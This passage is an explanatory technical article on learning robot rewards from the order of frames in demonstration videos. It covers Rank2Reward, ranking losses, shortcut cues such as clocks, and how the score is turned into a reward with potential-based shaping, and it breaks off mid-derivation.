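# Learning a Reward from the Order of Video Frames: Pairwise Ranking Classifiers and the Penalty for Unfamiliar States

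## Learning a reward from video that records no actions

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called a reward that grades the outcome, and changes its behavior to get higher rewards. In robotics, deciding how to compute the reward is often difficult. One option is to learn it from videos of the task done well. A classifier learns to tell which of two frames from the same video came later, and its score is used as the reward, so a robot gets a higher reward when its camera shows something resembling a later stage of the task. The best-known method of this kind is Rank2Reward, from the paper of that name by Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024).

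### Opening a drawer for a reward

Suppose a robot arm is learning to open a drawer. The arm and its control software are the agent. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, here a camera image, and chooses an action, here a small movement of the gripper. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, in practice a neural network that takes in images and outputs motor commands. One attempt at opening the drawer is a rollout. The agent receives a reward after every action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over a rollout. Later rewards usually count slightly less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just under 1.

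The simplest reward for the drawer is a sparse one: 1 when it is open and 0 otherwise. This reward is hard to get wrong, but an untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random and almost never hooks the handle and pulls. Every rollout gets 0, so training has no basis for preferring one over another. A shaped reward also gives feedback on partial progress, such as a little more reward as the gripper nears the handle and more again for each centimeter the drawer slides. But an agent rewarded for being near the handle may learn just to stay there. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the central trade-off of reward design as one between rewards that are easy to optimize but drift from what the designer wanted and rewards that match the intent but are too sparse to learn from. Much robotics work still uses sparse rewards, as the references in *Learning Process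 Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) show. They are workable when the policy already succeeds occasionally before training starts.

In a simulator, the shaped drawer reward takes a few lines of code because the program stores the handle's position. A real robot has no such variable. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the usual workarounds: building a vision system that finds the objects, writing task-specific rules over pixels, or fitting the surroundings with sensors. Building a vision system largely defeats the purpose of learning from raw images, which, as *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) points out, was to avoid a hand-built perception pipeline. Sensors are no better outside a laboratory. In the door-opening experiment of *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*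 (2016), the baseline robot got its reward from a motion sensor inside the door handle, and the experiment aimed to replace that sensor with a network that computes the reward from video. For some tasks, it isn't clear what to measure. Known positions give the distance to an object, but judging cleanliness requires other evidence, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

Language models now write a lot of reward code. In one run in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model wrote eight candidate rewards for pressing a button in simulation. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Using a language model automates the trial and error but doesn't remove it. The code also usually needs positions and contacts as inputs, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

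### Why the robot cannot simply copy the video

Videos of people opening drawers are easy to find, but such passive video shows a task being performed without recording the actions or motor commands. On its own, it can't be used for behavioral cloning, the obvious way to use a demonstration. Behavioral cloning is ordinary supervised learning in which a model learns to output the expert's action for each observation. To collect these pairs of observations and actions, someone has to steer the robot by remote control or guide its arm by hand while the system logs every motor command.

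Researchers have tried to recover the missing actions with inverse-dynamics models, which estimate the action that led from one frame to the next. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *TimeRewarder* that a reliable model needs a large amount of the robot's own experience, usually collected over several rounds. The estimates also tend to be too inaccurate for fine-grained tasks, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026). A newer approach learns a "latent action", an abstract code for whatever changed between two frames, and later uses robot data to map these codes onto real commands. Even then, *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that one visual change can correspond to several robot actions. For example, a drawer may slide out two centimeters because a gripper is pinching its handle or because a single finger is hooked behind it, and the video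 doesn't record the force. If the hand in the video is human, the robot may have no matching command at all.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead recovers a reward function from demonstrations, which can then be used to train a policy, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). If the reward depends only on what the camera shows, the demonstrations don't need to include actions. The reward function scores each frame, and the robot learns by practice which commands to its own arm produce high-scoring frames.

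The robot therefore has to practice, which takes time and wears down its hardware. A deeper problem is that the demonstrations do not determine a single reward, because many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. In the extreme case, a reward that is equal everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Every method needs a further assumption to choose among the rewards that fit.

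Adversarial imitation assumes that the agent should look like the expert. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the standard version, GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It trains a second network, the discriminator, on a mixture of the expert's data and the agent's. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, expert samples are labeled 1 and agent samples 0, and the discriminator learns to output the probability that a sample came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with that probability. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) reduces training to a loop of collecting experience with the current policy, updating the discriminator, and updating the policy. Ideally, training ends with the discriminator unable to tell the agent's data from the expert's, at which point the agent visits the same situations about as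 often as the expert does. GAIL used the expert's actions, but Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, left out the actions and got results comparable to those of methods that used them.

An agent that opens the drawer as the expert does will score well under such a reward, but the discriminator may give little guidance early in training. An untrained arm's movements look nothing like the expert's, so the discriminator quickly learns to tell them apart. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it could do this easily within a few updates, and the method needed an extra penalty on the discriminator to keep learning stable. Once the separation is nearly perfect, all the agent's frames get nearly the same low score, so a gripper one centimeter from the handle gets about as much reward as one pointing at the ceiling.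 Yang and colleagues criticize inverse reinforcement learning in general for producing rewards that are correct once the agent behaves optimally but poorly shaped before that. When they ran GAIL on a real arm, it managed to reach and to push an object but never learned to open the drawer. That is one group's run of a rival method, and Torabi and colleagues' results show that adversarial imitation from observation can work. Still, one would expect this failure on a task that takes several steps before anything looks right.

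### Frame order as a free label

Ranking methods rely on progress through the task rather than resemblance to the demonstration. Somebody who knows how to open a drawer seldom goes backwards, so frame 80 of the video almost always shows the drawer closer to being open than frame 20 does. Nobody has to label the frames, because the video file already records their order. To learn that order, a network must detect something that changes steadily through the task, such as the hand nearing the handle or the gap above the drawer front widening. It could also learn the order from an irrelevant cue, such as a clock on the wall. Its output can then score a half-finished attempt above one that has barely begun, which a confident discriminator fails to do.

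Yang and colleagues make the strict assumption that the demonstrations are optimal and that optimal behavior makes monotonic progress toward the goal. Real tasks don't always fit this assumption. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches out to open a drawer, puts something inside and withdraws. The hand passes through the same position twice, once with four steps left and once with one, and the two images look identical. A model given single images can only learn to predict the average, 2.5 steps, which is wrong both times. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model several consecutive frames in tasks where this happens often.

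The idea began outside robotics, in video understanding. *Rank Pooling for Action Recognition* (2015) fitted a ranking function to the frames of each video and used the function's parameters as a compact description of the video, which another program could use to recognize the action. In *Shuffle and Learn*, Misra, Zitnick and Hebert (2016) trained a network on about 900,000 triplets of frames to judge whether each triplet was in the right order. The purpose was to teach the network about bodies and motion before training it to recognize actions. They used three frames because two can be ambiguous. For example, two stills of a hand and a coffee cup could show someone picking the cup up or putting it down. Rank2Reward went back to pairs, which are easier to justify when every training video shows the same task running in the same direction.

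Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, learned a reward from the order of frames in human demonstrations. Their robot had to move an ultrasound probe until it got a clear image of a tumor-like mass inside a deformable container. They drew pairs of images from each demonstration and trained a model to give the later image the higher reward. Because a person searching for a tumor makes false moves, the model assumed only that later images were probably better, so the reward could sometimes fall. In a small grid-world test where the demonstrators had to explore before finding the goal, the ranking reward led to an average return of 7.42, against 3.31 for a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. When the demonstrators went straight to the goal, the two methods performed about equally, at 9.51 and 9.58.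 The spreads were wide, but the result suggests that frame order can be informative even when progress is not perfectly steady. Burke and colleagues focused on inferring the reward and left its use in policy search to later work.

In an MIT thesis of June 2023, Daniel Yang proposed Rank2Reward as a way to guide reinforcement learning from raw video (Yang, 2023). Yang published a paper on the method with Tjia and others at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024. According to its abstract, the method uses adversarial imitation to keep the agent from exploiting the learned reward. The later TimeRewarder predicts how far apart two frames are in time as well as which came first. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) traces a 2026 reinforcement-learning objective back to the 2016 ordering task.

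### The usual test bed

Most of the experiments on ranking rewards use Meta-World, a benchmark by Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019). It consists of 50 tabletop tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm, such as opening a drawer. Each action specifies a shift of the gripper in three dimensions and a force on its fingers. Each task has a hand-written, shaped reward that ranges from 0 to 10, where 10 means the task is solved. Researchers studying learned rewards can hide this reward from the agent during training and use it to grade the result.

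Scores from different papers may not be comparable, however. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that the benchmark's hand-written rewards had changed at some point and that researchers had kept comparing results across the two versions. Under the old rewards, a solved step of the pick-and-place task earned around 1,200. The choice of version can affect results more than the choice of method: one multi-task algorithm succeeded on 26% of attempts when trained on the old rewards and 74% when trained on the new ones. The version doesn't affect the training of an agent that uses only a learned reward, but it does affect the agent's score if that score is a total of hand-written reward. Yang and colleagues scored their simulated agents that way, whereas Liu and colleagues also counted successes, so their figures are not directly comparable.

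Both groups trained their simulated agents with DrQ-v2, an image-based reinforcement-learning algorithm by Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021). Its critic estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given situation, and its actor, which is the policy, shifts toward the actions that the critic rates highest. A replay buffer stores every step the agent takes, so both parts can learn from the same rollout many times. In its original form, the algorithm stacks three consecutive images of 84 by 84 pixels so that speed and direction are visible. It shifts each image at random by up to four pixels before learning from it, which keeps the network from fixing on incidental details. It also adds noise to the actions to make the agent explore, and reduces this noise over time.

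None of this depends on where the reward comes from, so a learned reward can replace the hand-written one. DrQ-v2 is no longer the state of the art. *V-Simba* (2026) describes it as the de facto architecture for many later image-based methods, but says there is room to improve its stability and how much its small network can represent. A failure in these experiments may therefore come from the learner rather than the reward.

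The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Collect passive videos of the task done well, and train a ranker, the classifier that says which of two frames from one video came later.
2. Turn the ranker's score for a single frame into a reward.
3. Lower that reward in states unlike any in the videos, with a discriminator or a substitute for one, because the ranker has seen only expert frames and can score other states far too high.
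4. Train the policy on the combined reward, updating the discriminator, if there is one, as the agent's behavior changes.
5. Check the policy against a measure of success that played no part in the learned reward.

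## Training a classifier to tell which of two frames came later

The ranker is an image network that takes a single frame s and outputs a number, the ranking score u(s). It is trained only to give the later of two frames from the same expert video the higher score, without target values for the scores themselves. Yang and colleagues train the ranker before the robot starts practicing, since training needs only the videos, and leave it unchanged afterwards.

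### From a video to a loss

The videos should show the same task done competently from start to finish. Liu and colleagues used 100 videos for each Meta-World task, recorded from scripted controllers. They deliberately widened the range of starting positions for the arm and the objects. With the benchmark's narrow default range, the agent's attempts start out looking almost exactly like the demonstrations, and some imitation methods can then succeed just by matching pixels.

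Each training example is a pair of frames from one video, with the later frame labeled "preferred". A video of 100 frames contains 4,950 such pairs, so a few demonstrations provide many training examples. Both frames have to come from the same video because people work at different speeds. Frame 60 of a slow demonstration may show a closed drawer while frame 40 of a fast one shows it half open.

The word "preferred" comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons that researchers also use to learn from human preferences. It converts two scores into a probability:

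P(i later than j) = exp u(i) / (exp u(i) + exp u(j))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp u(i) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j)))), the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a large difference gives a probability near 0 or 1. The cross-entropy loss for a pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the ranker assigns to the true order. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over many pairs.

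The Rank2Reward paper prints the model's formula with the wrong numerator, exp u(j) instead of exp u(i). A ranker trained on that formula would score the start of the task highest. The training objective printed just below the formula is correct.

Suppose that frame A shows the drawer closed, B shows the gripper on the handle and C shows the drawer open, and that the ranker currently scores them 0, 1 and 3.

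| Pair | Score gap | Probability of the true order | Loss | Loss if all scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| B, C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.018 |
| A, C | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.002 |

The ranker already orders all three pairs correctly, but the loss is not zero, so training continues to push the scores apart. The strength of the push on each pair is 1 − P, which is 0.269 for A and B but only 0.047 for A and C. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs whose labeled order the ranker gives the lowest probability. A mislabeled pair can get the strongest push, because a good ranker assigns the wrong label a probability near zero.

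### What the order leaves open

Adding 5 to every score gives 5, 6 and 8. The gaps stay the same, and so do the probabilities and losses. The labels therefore can't determine which score counts as zero.

The labels don't determine the scale of the scores either. Doubling the scores cuts the average loss from 0.163 to 0.049 without changing the order of any pair. Larger multiples bring the loss closer to zero, so when the labels are perfectly consistent, there is no best set of scores. How large the scores get depends on how long training runs and on any penalty that keeps the network's weights small.

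The labels also don't determine the spacing between scores. Scores of 0, 2 and 3 produce the same three losses as 0, 1 and 3, with the losses for A and B and for B and C swapped, so the labels don't favor placing B closer to A than to C. If the scores were limited to the range 0 to 3, the loss would be lowest with B halfway, at 1.5, however much of the task happened between A and B.

Inconsistent labels do pin down a scale. If one kind of frame comes after another in nine pairs out of ten, the best-fitting probability is 0.9 and the best-fitting gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. But this gap measures how reliably one kind of frame follows the other. It isn't a distance in seconds or centimeters. (TimeRewarder, which predicts the time between two frames, does have a fixed scale.)

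Both frames in a training pair come from the same video, so adding a different constant to each video's scores would fit the labels equally well. Scores from different videos are comparable only indirectly, because the network tends to give similar images similar scores. If half the videos show a white drawer and half a black one, the network could score every white-drawer frame above every black-drawer frame without contradicting the labels.

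### Choices in building the ranker

A ranker that scores each frame separately is always transitive, so if it puts B after A and C after B, it also puts C after A. A network that receives both frames together can compare details directly, such as whether the gripper has closed since the first image. But it may put B after A, C after B and A after C, or change its answer about which frame is later when the inputs are swapped. TimeRewarder takes two frames and trains on both orders with opposite labels, which encourages consistency without guaranteeing it. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that took one frame and predicted its position in the video. It did worse, but this is only indirect evidence against a single-frame ranker, because predicting a position is a different task from ranking.

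Recent systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, to make the comparison. In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), the model receives three camera views from before a movement and three from after it, along with reference images of the task's start and end. It returns a positive score for progress, a negative score for a setback and zero for no real change. One baseline in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) allows only +1 or −1, so it must output one of these even when nothing has changed. Both models score a single change, so measuring total progress requires adding many scores together. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that errors can accumulate as the scores are added. Scoring each frame on its own avoids this problem, but two frames that look alike get the same score regardless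 of what happened before them.

**Near or distant pairs.** If the two frames are drawn at random from a 100-frame video, only 2% of pairs are neighbors. Most pairs are far apart and easy to order, and the ranker learns the broad stages of the task from them. But the reward also has to show whether an agent's last small movement helped. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled each gap with probability proportional to 1 divided by its length, which raises the share of neighbors to about 19%. With uniform sampling, performance fell on two tasks that depend on precise contact, pushing a kettle with a stick and opening a window. Their model predicted temporal distance, though, and a ranker might gain less from the extra neighbors. An order label gives a tiny change as much weight as a large one, and it is most likely to be wrong for neighbors, where a brief hesitation can reverse the true order.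 Liu and colleagues describe Rank2Reward as ordering adjacent frames, but the objective Yang and colleagues published for it places no limit on the gap.

The encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, can be kept frozen or trained along with the ranker. Yang and colleagues froze an encoder that other researchers had trained on images. This reduces the compute needed for training and limits how much the ranker can memorize, but the features may leave out a small detail that matters, such as a two-millimeter gap above the drawer front. Liu and colleagues started from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and continued to train all of it. When they replaced CLIP with an encoder trained from scratch, their method and the two competing methods they tested, including Rank2Reward, all performed worse. Pretraining therefore seems to matter, but I know of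 no direct comparison between frozen and trained encoders for Rank2Reward's ranker.

Rank2Reward trains a separate ranker for each task, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation. To let one network handle many tasks, they also tried giving it an image of the goal as a second input. They trained this version on 20,000 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities, using the last frame of each clip as its goal. On four held-out clips, the score generally rose when the network received the true goal image, but did not rise consistently when it received one from another clip. Four plots are weak evidence, and no robot was trained with these scores. The plotted score also included the output of a discriminator trained to tell whether a frame and a goal image came from the same clip, so the ranker's own contribution is unclear. Zhang and colleagues note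 that goal images convey physical details that are hard to put into words, but can be sensitive to changes in viewpoint, object appearance and the body doing the task.

### When later does not mean further along

Yang and colleagues assume that the unknown true reward exceeds some positive number ε in every state, and suggest that the value of a state therefore rises along an optimal demonstration. The value is the total reward expected from that state onward under an optimal policy. But positive rewards alone don't make the value rise. If every step gives a reward of 1, the task ends after 100 steps and there is no discounting, the value falls from 100 to 0 as the video plays.

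Liu and colleagues give conditions under which the value rises with every frame. Each step before the goal has a reward of -1, the goal has a reward of 0, every action has a predictable result, and the expert takes the shortest route. Without discounting, the value is then minus the number of steps left, so it rises by exactly 1 per frame. Ranking only requires the value to rise by some amount from each frame to the next. It also requires that the stage of the task can be identified from each image alone, since the ranker receives nothing else.

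Pauses mildly violate the first condition. If a demonstrator stops for a second and the frames are identical, the ranker has to give them equal scores. The loss for each such pair stays at ln 2, or 0.693, and the network learns nothing from it. Real frames are never quite identical, though, so training pushes the network to separate them using whatever tiny differences exist.

Setbacks do more damage because they make the labels wrong. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drops a cup while moving it to a shelf. The frame after the drop shows less progress than the one before, but it gets a higher label because it comes later. Nie, Fan and colleagues mark such events and train the model to score the dropped cup below both the moment before the drop and the moment of recovery. Ordinary successful stretches keep labels based on time. In their tests,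 using both kinds of label led to better policies than using either alone. However, the events have to be annotated, whereas the order of frames comes with the video. A language model and human annotators marked the events independently, and on 8,146 recordings they agreed about the main type of event 87.56% of the time.

Look-alike frames can mislead the ranker even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' drawer example, the images run o0, o1, o2, o3, o1, og, so o1 appears both four steps and one step before the goal. The ranker gets contradictory labels because o2 and o3 both come after the first o1 but before the second. Among these three images, the only consistent label is that o3 follows o2. With all pairs weighted equally, minimizing the loss gives o2 a score about 0.53 below o1's and o3 a score about 0.53 above it. The score therefore drops when the robot moves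 from reaching for the drawer to the next stage of the task, even though it has done what the expert did. A model of temporal distance makes the same mistake because it averages o1's two distances from the goal to 2.5 steps, while o2 is three steps away.

Adding recent frames to the input helps only if they reach back far enough to show which visit to o1 is under way. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that longer histories are harder to use while the robot is moving.

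Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning rewards from exploratory demonstrations using probabilistic temporal ranking*, the longer version of their ultrasound paper, tested a ranking reward on five simulated control problems, using measurements such as joint angles instead of images and 100 demonstrations for each problem. On the two problems with a goal to reach, the ranking reward came close to the expert, scoring −189 against −150 for balancing a pendulum and −82 against −74 for swinging up a two-link arm. It failed on the three that require continuous movement. A one-legged hopper scored 183 against the expert's 3,437, while GAIL, the adversarial method, reached 3,416. Running and hopping consist of nearly identical strides, so there is no later stage for the ranker to recognize. These figures are the best of three training runs, so the successes are a little less convincing than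 they look and the failures are more so.

### Clocks, daylight and other shortcuts

A ranker can also get every pair right without learning anything about the task, by using any visible change that runs steadily in one direction. Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2024) use such changes deliberately in *Made to Order*. They train a network to put shuffled frames back in order, then look at which parts of the image it relied on. On time-lapse videos of clocks, the network relied on the hands and put 62.5% of unseen four-frame sequences in exactly the right order. In outdoor scenes, it could use changes such as moving shadows. It could not order sequences in which almost nothing changed or the changes were random.

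A clock on the wall in the videos is a serious problem for a robot's reward. Both frames of a pair come from the same video, so a score that rises with the time of day will order every pair correctly, even if the videos start at different hours. Such a score would go up while the robot stood still. Changing daylight is less of a problem if the videos are recorded at different times of day, because the room gets brighter in the morning and darker in the evening, and brightness then isn't a consistent clue to which frame came later. But if somebody records all the demonstrations in one afternoon, the classifier can use brightness to order the frames.

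*Made to Order* identifies two shortcuts that are invisible to a person, slow camera movement and traces left by video compression. It crops each frame slightly differently at random, so that a small shift of the whole picture between frames doesn't reveal their order, and it uses one video format throughout. Random changes of brightness should help against drifting light in the same way. The simplest precaution is to cover any clock that is visible in the frames.

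Work on a related problem suggests that such failures are easy to miss. De Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023), in *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, examined networks that estimate what percentage of an activity is complete at a given point in a video. On real videos, these networks did no better than counting frames and seemed to extract no useful visual information. The same methods did use visual information on an artificial dataset whose images directly showed the progress. A ranker that sees a single frame can't count frames, but it can get much the same information from a clock in the picture. Testing the ranker on new videos from the same room would not expose the problem, because the clock is in those videos too.

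### Learning from a search with an ultrasound probe

The demonstrations in Burke and colleagues' ultrasound study break the assumption of monotone progress by design. The operator cannot see into the container and has to search for the mass using the monitor. Pressing too lightly or hitting an air pocket spoils the image, so the view gets better and worse many times before it settles.

This kind of search is a problem for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method used for comparison. That method assumes that the probability that a demonstrator takes a path grows exponentially with the total reward along it. It therefore tends to assign high rewards to images that appear often, including the useless views that take up much of an operator's search. Temporal ranking handles these images better because poor views mostly come before good ones and so get lower scores.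 The order of two poor views is close to random, so their scores end up similar.

The model first compresses each 112-by-112-pixel image into 16 numbers using an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct an image from a short code. It then assigns a reward to each code using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each output. The probability that one image is later than another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards, which is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Burke and colleagues also built a version that replaces the Gaussian process with an ordinary neural network, which can handle more data but doesn't estimate uncertainty.

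Rank2Reward's loss uses the same formula, so it can also tolerate some labels that point the wrong way, but only if the network has to compromise between conflicting labels. A flexible enough network can fit every label, right or wrong. When Burke and colleagues trained the neural version without the autoencoder's reconstruction loss, its reward rose almost steadily through each demonstration, including the parts where the view got worse. They attribute this to overfitting to insignificant differences between images.

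They recorded ten demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm by hand. The target was a lump of adhesive putty, about 30 by 20 millimeters, in a soft container of ultrasound gel. To test the rewards, they collected 5,000 human judgments about which of two images was better and used them to rank roughly 5,000 images. The ranking reward agreed with this ordering better than the maximum-entropy rewards did. It also did better than a model whose output was trained to increase linearly with time, which suggests that order is a safer label than elapsed time when progress is uneven. The linear model also did worse than ranking in the grid-world test, scoring 2.77 with exploratory demonstrations and 7.39 with direct ones.

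The robot then searched for the mass 15 times with each reward, using the same image features and search procedure. The procedure, Bayesian optimization, estimates the reward across probe positions and chooses where to look next, favoring positions where the estimate is high or uncertain. Each search lasted about five minutes. With the ranking reward, the robot found the mass consistently, and its final images had an average human-based rating of 0.254 (standard deviation 0.079). With the maximum-entropy reward, it missed the mass more often, and the average rating was 0.119 (standard deviation 0.198).

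Some of ranking's advantage in this comparison may come from the number of training examples rather than from a better assumption about how people search. Burke and colleagues point out that ranking had 50,000 pairs of images to learn from, whereas the maximum-entropy method had only ten data points because it treated each demonstration as one. The experiment also used only one kind of target, in a gel-filled container. The robot never trained a policy on the reward but started a new search each time, within a volume of 50 by 50 by 30 millimeters above the container.

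## Turning the ranking score into a reward

The ranker's training labels don't determine the zero point or the scale of its scores. Anyone who uses the scores as a reward has to choose both, and these choices can change what the agent learns to do.

### Paying the logarithm of progress

Yang and colleagues compare each frame s with the frame s0 at which the task starts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that s comes later depends only on the gap u(s) − u(s0). They set u(s0) to zero, which leaves the progress probability:

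p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s)))

The starting frame gets 0.5, because it ties with itself. Frames that score higher get more than 0.5, and those that score lower get less. At every step the agent receives the natural logarithm of this value, log p(s), as its reward, which is always negative and approaches zero as the score rises.

The logarithm comes from looking for the policy that makes it most likely that every state it visits is ahead of the start. If the comparisons were independent, that probability would be the product of all the p(s), and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so each step would contribute its own log p(s). (The paper writes the joint event with a union sign, which would mean that at least one state is ahead. The sum of logarithms fits "every state".)

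The comparisons aren't independent, though, because successive frames are nearly identical. If the gripper rests on the handle for ten frames with p = 0.731, the product is about 0.04, even though the ten comparisons are one comparison repeated ten times. The total therefore isn't a believable probability. It can still work as a reward, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that.

A better argument for log p(s) is that it rises steadily along a good demonstration, much as a value function does. If a score ranked all states in the same order as the true value function, and every action had a predictable result, an agent could act well by choosing the action that led to the highest-scoring next state. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that agents trained on value-like rewards can learn quickly and end up close to optimal. The argument depends on how accurate the score is in the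 states the agent visits.

### The zero point and the scale

In the drawer example, frame A shows the drawer closed, B shows the gripper on the handle and C shows the drawer open. If their scores are 0, 1 and 3, adding the same constant to all three changes the rewards but not the ranking loss.

| Scores of A, B, C | Rewards log p | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | −0.693, −0.313, −0.049 | 0.380 | 0.265 |
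| −5, −4, −2 (all lowered by 5) | −5.007, −4.018, −2.127 | 0.989 | 1.891 |
| 5, 6, 8 (all raised by 5) | −0.0067, −0.0025, −0.0003 | 0.0042 | 0.0021 |
| 0, 4, 12 (all multiplied by 4) | −0.693, −0.018, −0.000006 | 0.675 | 0.018 |

When the start has a score of zero, reaching the handle earns more than opening the drawer. Lowering every score by 5 makes opening the drawer earn more, because a small rise in the score raises log p by 1 − p times that amount. Log p therefore rises almost as much as the score when p is tiny, and hardly at all when p is close to 1.

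The shift can even change which policy is best. Suppose a cautious policy always ends at B, while a bold one ends at C half the time and at A otherwise. With scores of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C, the cautious policy is better, with an average reward of −0.313 against −0.371 for the bold one. Lowering every score by 5 changes the averages to −4.018 for the cautious policy and −3.567 for the bold one, so the bold policy is now better. A robot could therefore learn different behavior from two rankers with the same loss.

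Yang and colleagues' published algorithm trains the ranker on the ranking loss alone and has no step that sets the starting score to zero. A simple fix is to average the ranker's scores over the first frames of the demonstrations and subtract that average from every score. If the starting scenes vary a lot, subtracting the score of each rollout's own first frame would be closer to the definition.

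Subtraction doesn't fix the scale of the scores. Long training can spread them out, as in the last row of the table, where reaching the handle earns 97% of the possible gain and pulling the drawer open adds almost nothing. If the score rose evenly from 0 to 20 over a demonstration, the second half of the task would change the reward by less than 0.00005. The ranker would still order those frames perfectly, but its reward would be too flat to guide the agent through them. Dividing the scores by a constant before applying the logistic function restores the slope. A constant that brings the score at the end of a typical demonstration to about 2 or 3 keeps p below roughly 0.95.

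*Reward-Zero* (2026), which measures progress with language embeddings, describes a related problem in which rewards for changes in progress shrink near the goal and the robot's last movements can become sluggish. It adds a term that switches on as progress passes a threshold and increases the reward for further improvement.

### Paying for the level or for the change

A reward of log p(s) measures the level of progress, so an agent that has opened a drawer halfway keeps receiving the reward for a half-open drawer at every step. A difference reward depends on the change in progress from one frame to the next, so an agent that stops moving receives nothing more. Zhang and colleagues consider differences a natural fit for reinforcement learning.

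*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, rewards changes in progress. Once the bulb is in its socket it stays there, so rewarding the level of progress would encourage the robot to stand on the ladder until time ran out. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared a level reward with a difference reward by training a model to carry out long visual tasks with software tools. It measured progress as the share of subgoals that a checking program had verified. The level reward counts a verified subgoal again at every later step, while the difference reward counts it only once in total, even if it is lost and regained. The difference reward led to a modest gain of 3.2 percentage points in completion rate on a set of 500 test episodes, though the agents weren't robots.

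A reward based on differences in the ranking score must subtract as much when the score falls as it adds when the score rises by the same amount. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal was rewarded for progress and learned to ride in circles. Riding in a circle produces a net reward only if the reward for moving toward the goal is larger than the penalty for moving away.

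### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules out such loops. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add this to the task reward on each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The ranking score, p(s) or log p(s) could each serve as Φ. Over a rollout of T steps, the discounted total of F is:

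[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

The γΦ(s1) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s1) in the second, and later terms cancel the same way, leaving only γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0). If the rollout goes on forever and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the rollout ends, setting the final state's potential to zero removes that term. Either way, F adds −Φ(s0) to the return whatever the agent does, so the best policy under the task reward alone is still best. The ranker's zero point and scale no longer affect which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy, unless one knows more about the task.

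Although F adds the same amount to every policy's return, it helps by making good actions easier to recognize early in training. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora showing that, for simple agents that keep a table of action values, learning with F is equivalent to learning without it but starting from Φ as the initial guess of each state's value. The agent therefore needs much less exploration if Φ is a good guess, but takes time to unlearn a bad one.

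The shaping guarantee is useful only when there is a task reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the average potential of the starting states. If the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy has the same return, so opening the drawer is no better than leaving it shut. Bahrpeyma therefore limits the guarantee to rewards added to a task reward and excludes learned rewards that replace it. Rank2Reward learns from passive video and has no task reward to add to, so its reward can't be only a shaping term.

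Leaving the final potential in place instead of setting it to zero would reward the agent for ending the rollout in an advanced state, through the term γ^T Φ(sT). But with γ = 0.99 and 250 steps, discounting reduces this term to only 8% of Φ(sT) at the start of the rollout.

### Leaving out the discount factor

Many systems pay the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ. It looks like a harmless simplification, but the plain difference is equal to the shaping term plus a small level reward:

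Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

In a rollout that never ends, the discounted total of the bracket is −Φ(s0), so the return is:

−Φ(s0) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s1) + γΦ(s2) + γ²Φ(s3) + …]

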